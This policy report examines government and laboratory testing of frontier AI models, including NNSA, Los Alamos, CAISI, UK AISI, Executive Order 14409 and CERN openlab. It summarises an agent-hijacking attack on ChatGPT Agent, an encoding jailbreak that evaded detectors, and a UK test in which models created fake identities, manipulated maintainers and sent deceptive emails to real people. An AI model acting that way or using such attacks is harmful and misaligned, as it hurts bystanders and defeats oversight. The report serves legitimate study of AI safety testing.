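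NSPM-11 also calls for a test range for national security uses of AI and standard test methods, both for systems that agencies want to use. As part of a programme to protect American AI from theft and other attacks, it calls for joint red-team exercises with "willing" companies, in which testers attack a system as a malicious user would. The government handles dangerous cyber abilities in models intended for public release under a separate, voluntary scheme. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both the scheme and the memorandum.

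### Red-teaming Claude for nuclear knowledge

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for bringing the laboratories into testing. If a model gives detailed advice on designing a warhead, a company's own staff usually can't tell whether the advice is accurate, because the information needed to check it is classified.

Anthropic took this problem to NNSA in April 2024. According to the company's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* (2025), NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming its Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as they happen.

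NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate over 300 more, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* (2025). Anthropic ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and tried again.

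The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. The second figure sounds the most impressive, but it rests on rather few prompts. With no false alarms, every mistake must have been a dangerous prompt that the classifier missed. If *p* is the share of prompts that were dangerous, then 5.2% of *p* has to equal the overall error rate of 3.8%:

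*p* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

So a set of 300 prompts would have had about 220 dangerous ones and 80 harmless ones. By the same reasoning as for rare behaviours, if none of the 80 harmless prompts caused a false alarm, that would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 4%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it kept back fresh prompts for the final measurement. If it reused prompts that had helped it correct the classifier, the figures will make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

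A false-alarm rate well below 4% could still cause trouble, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear matters are harmless. If 10 out of 100,000 such conversations were dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones, and someone would have to sort them.

Anthropic switched the classifier on for part of Claude's traffic. During a period of heavy news from the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing events. A second program, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic's account gives no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic, so it is hard to know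 how well the classifier works outside the test set.

NNSA gained a lot from this partnership, more than most public partners get from an AI company. It had access to the models for a year, and its advice changed a product that people use. But Anthropic does not say what the red-teamers found, which safeguards were on while they worked, or whether they could do more than send queries. NNSA tested the classifier on invented prompts and apparently never saw it work on real ones. Anthropic decides how much traffic the classifier covers and could turn it off. The company said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

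### The biology study at Los Alamos

Los Alamos announced a safety research project with OpenAI in July 2024. OpenAI said the laboratory's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead it. Most tests of a model's biological knowledge use written questions, but this one would take place in a laboratory because beginners often find carrying out a protocol harder than knowing it.

Los Alamos National Laboratory first described a study in which experts would carry out and troubleshoot safe, standard tasks with help from GPT-4o, which could process images and speech. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a pilot with novices and a reasoning model. The participants were laboratory employees who had never done wet-lab work. Some had the AI model, while a control group had only the internet, and the researchers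 recorded which stages of the experiment people completed and how they went about it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), the task was to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to make insulin and then purify the insulin. This is harmless but uses some of the skills that someone trying to cause harm would need.

In its summary, the laboratory says the findings show "ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", for good purposes and bad, but gives no figure for the size of the effect. Any figure would deserve little weight, because this was a pilot and people who work at a nuclear weapons laboratory are not typical beginners, even if they have no wet-lab experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and still counts hands-on skill as a significant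 barrier for non-experts. The pilot is better evidence that a national laboratory can run this sort of test than of how dangerous the models are.

OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. Los Alamos designed the experiment, funded it from its own research budget and put it through its own ethics board, and its scientists published the result under the laboratory's name. This division of labour was healthy because it gave the laboratory much more independence than an evaluator has when the company sets the terms and reviews the draft.

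Seventeen months passed between the announcement and the paper, while evaluators often have three weeks or less to test a model before its release. Governments can learn from bench studies which abilities are worth worrying about and roughly what screen-based tests miss, but the studies take too long to inform a decision about whether to release a particular model next month.

### Tester or customer

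On a hopeful reading, hosting a company's model helps build the capacity to test frontier models for nuclear or biological dangers. Such testing requires cleared people, a secure machine big enough to run the model, and staff who know how such models behave, all of which take years to build up. Los Alamos now has a classified supercomputer that has run a company's weights, and OpenAI has researchers with clearances. The arrangement also addresses the problem of whose machines to use, since the laboratory could run tests on Venado that OpenAI would be unable to watch. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, similarly sees the Genesis Mission as a chance for the government to build the capacity to "understand and govern" AI-enabled science.

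The other reading is that the laboratory has become a customer. It has a product it likes, a supplier that reviews how it uses the product, and no published right to examine the product or the supplier. Even the large events fit this reading. At an "AI Jam Session", more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried OpenAI's models on problems from their own fields and gave the company feedback to help it improve its systems. This work is useful, but the scientists had access to use the models rather than to examine them.

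The order of events favours the second reading, or at least weakens the first. NNSA began red-teaming Claude in April 2024 and Los Alamos announced the biology study that July, but the weights of o3 did not reach Venado until May 2025. The best safety work therefore started without a hosted model. Testing may even have led to hosting, since OpenAI presented the Venado agreement as building on the biology work. Neither side describes a completed safety test on the Venado copy in its announcements, though the guardrail research that the laboratory planned may include some, and classified results would not appear in a press release.

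Dependence also changes what a laboratory can afford to find. Scientists who rely on a model every day lose something if its maker takes offence, and the government has little leverage when only a few companies can supply a replacement. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". NSPM-11 tries to deal with this by taking away the company's power to cut the government off. That would make it safer for a laboratory to report bad news about a model it already has, though not about one it hopes to get next year. (The Energy Department also has the older difficulty of promoting a technology while judging its dangers.)

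Los Alamos has the capacity to test models, and it would be odd to leave it unused. The laboratory seems to lack mainly permission, which is much easier to provide than a supercomputer. The Genesis order already directs the energy secretary to write standard model-sharing agreements. One clause in them could let laboratory staff red-team and fine-tune any model the laboratory hosts, and another could let them send the results to CAISI, which already works with other agencies through a taskforce. A company could not easily object that the first clause puts its weights at greater risk if the laboratory already holds them. Neither clause would give the laboratory a model before its release, and Los Alamos would still be testing whichever version OpenAI chose to provide.

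## Government testing of models before release

Memoranda of understanding with five AI developers allow CAISSI to look for dangerous abilities in their models, often before release. Los Alamos seems to lack this permission. Since June 2026, developers have also been able to give the government access to models through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cyber agency.

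### The agreements with five developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two memoranda in August 2024 with what was then called the US AI Safety Institute. The memoranda covered access to major new models and joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. NIST announced that the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement did not require either company to adopt the suggestions.

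Because a measurement agency has more expertise in testing than in subjects such as nerve agents, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's experts came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. They can take part in evaluations and regularly comment on the centre's work.

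On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its two older partnerships had survived a change of president and continued under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST said CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

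NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the companies had not released. The agreements cover assessments both before and after release, and NIST did not separate the two, so the total does not show how many took place before release. It would also count a brief test the same as a two-month study. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters because some taskforce members can ask a model their best questions only there.

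NIST announced all these agreements without publishing their texts. Outsiders therefore don't know how long before release a company hands over a model, how deeply evaluators may examine it, who can publish the results, or what happens after a bad result. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer. The Commerce Department removed a section describing the newer agreements from a government website the month they were announced, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

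Meta was the most obvious company not taking part. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was publicly urging Meta in June to submit its models. The White House had to ask because the government had no legal right to test them.

### What the tests found

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the results of one of the first joint British and American tests, which took place in late 2024. The American team gave the model 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 18 (45%), while the best of the earlier models used for comparison solved 14 (35%). If the challenges are treated as a random sample of such problems, the 45% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A government can use scores like these to judge roughly how capable a model is, but they don't identify specific problems for the company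 to fix.

Attacks on finished products have led to more visible changes. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, could operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked before it attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. OpenAI at first believed its other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let an attacker control the agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

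CAISI's testing of OpenAI's product is probably the best public example of a government test making an AI product safer. It was also an easy case, because OpenAI had strong reasons to fix a flaw that let strangers into its customers' accounts, and the repair took a day. Early access helped CAISI prepare, but CAISI found the flaws after the launch.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent and then in GPT-5. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that did not refuse requests, let the testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitor, and switched off some protections so they could look for weaknesses behind them. The two teams sometimes talked every day. The institute filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, policy changes and further training of its filters.

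Anthropic gave the two governments similar access. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testing at several stages of a model's development. Among other things, the testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks many kinds of forbidden answers. It encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's usual detectors missed them. Anthropic responded by redesigning part of its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching only the one example.

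NIST has confirmed that both companies made concrete security improvements as a result of these tests. Most of the detail, however, comes from the companies, which chose what to describe and would probably not have publicized a flaw they had decided was too expensive to fix. These cases therefore show that testing can improve security, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

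In May 2026 the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. The administration's plans appeared to favour the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A draft order would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days with a new model. President Trump postponed the signing a few hours before it was due, CyberScoop reported. The order he signed on 2 June sets a limit of 30 days.

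Its third section, in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out a route with four steps:

1. *Benchmark.* The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber abilities, and set a threshold.
2. *Designation.* The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting officials who include the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still under development.
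3. *Access.* The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. *Partners.* The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers five still complies with the order. The period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, the government's testing period would start on 1 September at the earliest. After it ended, the developer would have two months to fix any problems the testers had found, though the order does not provide for testing the fixes. If the developer released the model to partners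 and the public on the same day, it would have to make the fixes during the testing period.

A full 30 days includes about 21 working days, which just meets the European code's standard for most evaluations. The limit is sensible if evaluators get most of that time.

The order's testing process covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing pathogens would not be a covered frontier model, so biological and chemical testing still depends on CAISI's separate agreements. The order gives Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, a consulting role in designing the process, even though CAISI, which is part of Commerce, had by then done more of this work than any other civilian office in the US government.

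Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This is narrower than the ban on licensing that some coverage describes, because Congress could still create a licence and the order does not change any powers agencies already have under other laws. The administration used an existing power of this kind in June to make Anthropic suspend a model.

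Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that only the access is voluntary. The NSA applies the label by means of a classified benchmark that a company cannot see or contest, he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense (2026) reported. He is right about the label, although under section 3 the label by itself does very little. A designated model's developer has no duty to submit it, delay it or alter it. (The NSA would also struggle to benchmark an unreleased model that nobody had given it.)

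The more serious worry is how officials might use the label outside the order. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had to get government approval for the lists of organisations that received their strongest cyber models early. The companies had previously drawn up these lists themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed that report and a White House official's reply that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be true, since a company that had just seen a competitor suspend a model on government orders might readily seek approval even if it was not required to.

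### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary arrangement. On 4 August 2026 the White House went through the finished framework, which it does not plan to publish, with staff from a group of companies. Only companies in the process will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system.

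Public accounts of the arrangement come from people who attended the meeting or spoke to someone who did. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies there, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. One source told Nolan that the framework did not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A mixed group of officials would conduct the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

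Companies are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The tested model is then more likely to be the one customers get, but a company that learns of a serious fault a few days before launch has already spent its marketing budget and told its customers the date. Testing an early version as well would leave more time for repairs but create more work for everyone.

Submitted models would sit in high-security environments that log every use. Nolan also relayed an Axios report that the framework would limit employees' access to these models. If the limit applies to the company's own staff, the company would give up some use of its model for up to a month, and the government would have something closer to a control right than anything in the order. The limit might also reduce the risk from models that companies use internally before release, which outside testing has mostly missed.

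Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Officials told major developers so in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). One practical reason to leave them out is that the government can download and test them after release. But the exclusion is odd if the aim is to prevent harm, because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. A company can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it after a bad test result, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

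The secrecy may also discourage companies from joining the scheme, which depends on their participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported the day after the meeting a concern that companies officials had not briefed may not opt in because they don't know what they would be opting into. Smaller developers complained to Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" models, which would favour the large firms that were at the meeting.

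### The NSA as tester and user

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies the agency was talking to, or say whether any of them had provided an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model on a company's servers, running a copy inside a government system, or having a model for security tests of classified networks. The remark therefore does not establish how much safety testing is taking place, if any.

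The NSA is a plausible choice to test models' cyber abilities. Its staff know how real attacks work, and they can compare a model's performance with methods that no public benchmark contains. But the agency also wants to use the models it tests. The New York Times reported that the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

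One part of the NSA may see a model's skill at breaking into computers as a danger, while another sees it as an asset. If a test shows that a model can find a certain kind of flaw in widely used software, a safety office would want the developer to restrict that ability and the software's maker to fix the flaw. An intelligence officer might prefer to leave both the ability and the flaw in place for a while. The order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to coordinate software repairs. But it does not require the NSA to tell a model's developer everything it has learned, and it provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

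### CAISI stops reporting

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*) that administration officials had restrained CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary (*White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*), they had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but the Associated Press later reported the halt as fact.

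The pause does not seem to have been total. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. Foreign models may be exempt. If so, the public can read about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of the American models that most Americans use.

In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings again as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's part in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers and developers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied in the commerce secretary, who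 nominally ran CAISI.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISSI. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

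The Associated Press then reported on 8 November, citing two former government officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director. One director had lasted only days in April and the next had lasted a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needed.

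None of this reporting shows that anyone changed a finding, but the structure is still poorly suited to testing. The same White House that promotes American AI would oversee the people who know when a model does badly, and because the arrangement is informal, Congress would have few written records to examine later.

Officials have publicly given only part of the case for secrecy. They have cited coordination problems and the work of implementing the order, and the order itself treats the cyber benchmark as classified. There are other plausible reasons. If NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them. A detailed report on how a model broke into one type of system would help attackers break into others like it. Companies may also share more if they trust the government to keep it confidential, and the order promises them protections on confidentiality, intellectual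 property and insider risk.

These are good reasons to hide test questions, exploits and trade secrets. They are much weaker reasons to hide how many days the government gets, how a company asks for a review, or what makes a bank a trusted partner. Publishing a bare statement that a model was tested, for how long, and whether it crossed the threshold would tell an attacker almost nothing. (It might embarrass a company, which is a different matter.)

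### Assessors from federal research centres

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan Liu, proposed a check that would leave the classified process in place. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a technical mistake. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. These organisations work mainly for a government sponsor and are often run by universities or non-profits. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

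Under the proposal, the assessors would examine the evaluation, but cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the government's procedure for approving cloud services. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for "trusted partners", a term the order does not define.

The practical case for using these centres is strong because they already have secure buildings, cleared staff and defence contracts, and the limits on their outside work keep them from depending on fees from AI developers. Liu concedes that another layer adds delay and expense. The delay need not be large if the assessors check the benchmark in advance and only sample its results, but it would be a problem if they had to review every model within the 30 days.

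The assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government, however. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. They would be well placed to catch an honest error in the benchmark, but would find it hard to resist a department that wanted a particular answer. Assessors who take no money from developers could still depend on them in other ways. Scientists at Los Alamos, itself an FFRDC, have come to rely on OpenAI's model. The proposal also would not require companies to submit models, so it would improve the assessment of only those they chose to offer.

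### Britain's institute

Some leading AI developers were slow to give UK AISI access to their models before release. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the institute some early access but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but hard to put into practice. Companies also worried about having to satisfy a different tester in every country.

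By the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart were jointly testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In its account of the 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute describes its aims as helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. When it changed its name in February 2025, it also narrowed its focus to security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, complained in Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be dropping bias and discrimination as a priority. The narrower remit probably helped evaluators of dangerous abilities, since it concentrated staff on the work that the companies had agreed to support.

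In April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through UK AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the time, Anthropic had not released the model to the public, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company.

Three months later, the institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave both models internet access and turned off important safety filters. According to Nolan, Mythos 5 then took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain real projects, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Researchers don't fully understand why the models moved from the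 test environment to real targets.

With their filters off, the models affected bystanders in the way a copy controlled by an attacker might have. The institute is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring, though it would have been better to have these before testing. But it published an embarrassing account of its own tests within weeks, when CAISI was not publishing any results on American models.

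This access did not last through the year. Anthropic kept a later model, Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected US organisations could use the model at first, and others would get it later. The institute could still find faults then, but it had missed the period when its findings could most easily change the safeguards. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework, which the British institute is not allowed to read, stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the better-funded British institute could lose its early access.

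### What the British memoranda promise

The British government has also signed broader memoranda with three developers: Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They mostly concern economic growth, public services and science. The Anthropic memorandum is largely about how the government might use AI to improve services. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible investment in British data centres and uses of AI in areas such as justice and education. It also provides for the company to share more technical information with UK AISI.

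The DeepMind memorandum goes furthest in putting scientific tools and safety research side by side. On the science side, DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to four systems:

- AI co-scientist, which proposes and criticises research hypotheses;
- AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms;
- AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA;
- WeatherNext, a family of weather-forecasting models.

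DeepMind also said it would open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 for research on materials, including superconductors. Robots there would make and examine hundreds of materials a day, with the company's Gemini models built into the process. Priority access only lets researchers use DeepMind's tools, and the laboratory belongs to the company. The promises are fairly concrete, but the announcement did not give a quota for British researchers or a price.

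DeepMind and UK AISI made a safety research agreement alongside the wider memorandum. DeepMind agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute, publish joint reports, and hold regular technical discussions. The two would study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, whether a model can harm a person's wellbeing while following instructions correctly, and how AI may affect different kinds of work.

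The research agreement could give the institute access to a model's original reasoning, which ordinary customers rarely get. Developers often show customers only a summary, but a researcher who wants to know whether the reasoning reveals a hidden plan needs the original. Joint publication is also valuable because it lets other researchers check the findings. However, the agreement promises cooperation only on questions that both sides have chosen. It does not set a number of days for testing a new Gemini model before launch or require the launch to wait for the results.

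That omission matters because DeepMind's record on timing is mixed. It was the most forthcoming of the large developers in early 2024, but Google told TIME in 2025 that it had given UK AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release. The government could have asked for a fixed testing period in December, when it had some bargaining power because DeepMind was gaining scientific users, a laboratory site and a closer relationship with a possible large customer. The memorandum covers both tools and safety but doesn't make either depend on the other, so DeepMind could deliver every scientific tool on time and still send the next model to the institute late.

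## What CERN gains by owning the facility

CERN owns its accelerators and data centre, and technology companies bring their products to its site for testing. Google DeepMind, by contrast, kept both its models and its laboratory under its memorandum with Britain.

### A laboratory that belongs to its members

CERN's rights come from a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Under it, CERN builds and runs its own machines, and a Council of member states approves its programmes and budget. The Council also appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory, and can dismiss him or her by a two-thirds majority. Outsiders invited to work there, presumably including a chip maker's engineers, come under the Director-General's authority.

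Member states fund CERN roughly in proportion to national income. For 2026, CERN lists 25 member states contributing a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs (CHF). Germany pays CHF 252 million, about 120 times Estonia's CHF 2.1 million, but each country has one vote and companies have none.

Because CERN owns its machines, it doesn't have to negotiate for access to them, or for permission to inspect them or switch them off. A member government has less direct power because it acts mainly through the Council, and the treaty forbids CERN's staff from taking instructions from any government.

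### How a company joins openlab

CERN openlab, founded in 2001, is CERN's partnership with technology firms. It runs in three-year phases, and CERN openlab's *Phase VIII Strategy (2024-2026)* (2024) sets out the current terms. Every company pays CHF 30,000 a year. A company that also contributes at least CHF 300,000 a year in equipment, services or funded staff is a Partner, and one that contributes less is an Associate. Projects also carry an overhead of about 10% for administration and support.

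These sums are small for CERN. Ten Partners paying the minimum would bring in CHF 3.3 million a year, less than 0.3% of what the member states pay. Some give more, and the free hardware is useful, but CERN could lose any one Partner without much harm to its budget.

The head of openlab, a CERN employee, coordinates the programme and negotiates the contracts with help from CERN's lawyers. CERN's technical experts assess the proposals. Partners get seats on a Collaboration Board, which meets once a year to review progress. Companies have more say over their own projects, since each needs a separate agreement and CERN cannot make a company contribute anything.

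CERN openlab (2011) described its work as "decoupled" from CERN's purchasing. This is a sensible precaution, because lending equipment should not earn a company a sale, and the people who test a product should not also negotiate its price.

Ownership of inventions depends on the project. Alberto Di Meglio, then head of openlab, described the usual approach in *CERN Open Innovation Project Steps Up Collaboration* (Murphy, 2015). If a result is useful only inside a company's product, such as a plug-in, CERN will let the company own it. CERN tends to keep technologies that work on their own. Whoever owns the result, the other parties can use it for free in their development work but need a separate licence to use it in production.

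CERN's general rules for joint research, set out in its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020), go further by requiring free access to a partner's existing technology where CERN needs it to use the joint results in its scientific programme. A US laboratory's standard research agreement gives the government a licence only to new inventions. If a public laboratory and an AI company fine-tuned a model together, a clause like CERN's could let the laboratory keep using the company's underlying model, though the laboratory would still have only use access.

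CERN's publication rules favour openness. The treaty requires it to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or make them generally available. Jones (2013), an earlier head of openlab, gave its default as "public unless explicitly marked otherwise" in the presentation *Governance*. But CERN also signs non-disclosure agreements with companies. A chip maker could mark its design details, or perhaps an early benchmark, as confidential. Whether CERN could publish a fault would then depend on what it had signed.

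### Testing Intel's chips

ITPro's *How CERN helps test Intel's tech* reported in 2009 that Intel had been sending openlab unreleased chips for many years. One long-running project concerned Intel's "many-core" processors, which split a calculation among dozens of simple processing units. In 2010 openlab's staff moved a complex benchmark program onto a development version within a few days, according to openlab's technology chief, whom Intel quoted when it announced the product line.

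The praise suited Intel, but openlab's staff also published the drawbacks. When they later tested the next version, called Knights Corner, they wrote that its processing units still used an old design that carried out instructions strictly in order, and that it had little memory for running several processes at once. They expected the following version to remove both limits. This is close to what a government evaluator would like to do with an AI model: try it early, run its own tests and tell the public what is wrong. (The faults in question made physics programs slower, and Intel had less reason to hide them than an AI developer has to hide a dangerous ability.)

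Openlab also tested an Intel device that combined an ordinary processor with a chip that users can reconfigure for a particular task. CERN wanted to know whether the device could help filter collisions in real time, since the detectors produce far more data than anyone can store. Girone, who now heads openlab, reported that it made sorting 50 times faster, cube roots 35 times faster and a standard graphics calculation 12 times faster.

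Those figures are for single operations. If sorting took a tenth of a program's running time, making it 50 times faster would shorten the whole run by just under 10%. CERN could work out the overall gain because it had the device, its own software and a realistic stream of data. An AI evaluator with only a company's benchmark scores can't make the equivalent calculation.

CERN could do all of this without Intel's blueprints because it had the chip on its own premises and could run any program on it. An evaluator with a model's weights can do the same with the model. But CERN would have had to ask Intel how the chip was designed or what Intel's internal tests had found.

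### Openlab's work on AI

Much of openlab's current AI work concerns models built for physics. With the memory maker Micron, it is studying how to run AI on detector data in the tiny fraction of a second available to decide which data to keep. In the CERN openlab report for 2024, the leader of the data-selection system at ATLAS, one of the large detectors, credited openlab with helping to start projects on anomaly detection, which looks for collisions that don't fit known patterns. Openlab also plans to train a foundation model, a general model that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The Simons Foundation, a US science charity, is a partner in that area.

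CERN can inspect and alter a model it trains itself, but it would learn very little from such a model about whether a commercial chatbot can help someone build a weapon. The CERN openlab strategy of November 2024 listed OpenAI among companies of interest for generative AI that openlab had not yet been in contact with. The partners shown in the openlab report for 2025 include Intel, NVIDIA and Siemens, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Companies provide openlab with chips, storage and cloud services, but there is no sign so far that a frontier developer has provided a model for safety testing.

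### The Microsoft licence

CERN's position is much weaker with software it only licenses. Microsoft charged it academic prices for about 20 years. *The MALT Project* (Ormancey and Smith, 2019) reports that the company revoked CERN's academic status in 2017 and that the old contract ran out at the end of February 2019. The new contract charged by the number of users, and CERN had about 40,000 accounts with mailboxes.

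Ormancey's *Migrating to open-source technologies* reports that the change raised licence costs more than tenfold. CERN negotiated a ten-year phase-in, but even a tenfold rise spread evenly over that period would be about 26% a year. Ormancey explains that CERN got into this position because good terms attract an institution to a product, and once everybody there uses it, the supplier has less reason to keep the terms good. The same could happen with AI. If OpenAI withdrew the 75% discount it offered the US national laboratories in 2026, their price would quadruple.

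CERN responded with the MALT project, which looked for open-source replacements and tried to cut the number of licences. Email was hard to replace. *Mail & Groupware based on Dovecot & Open-Xchange* (Brillault and Tenaglia, 2023) describes two pilots. The first, from 2019, performed poorly with standard mail programs. The second ran well on CERN's own hardware and hit no technical "show-stoppers", but it did not officially support Microsoft's Outlook and lacked features such as letting a secretary send mail on someone else's behalf. In 2021 CERN reassessed its Outlook users' needs and chose Microsoft's online service.

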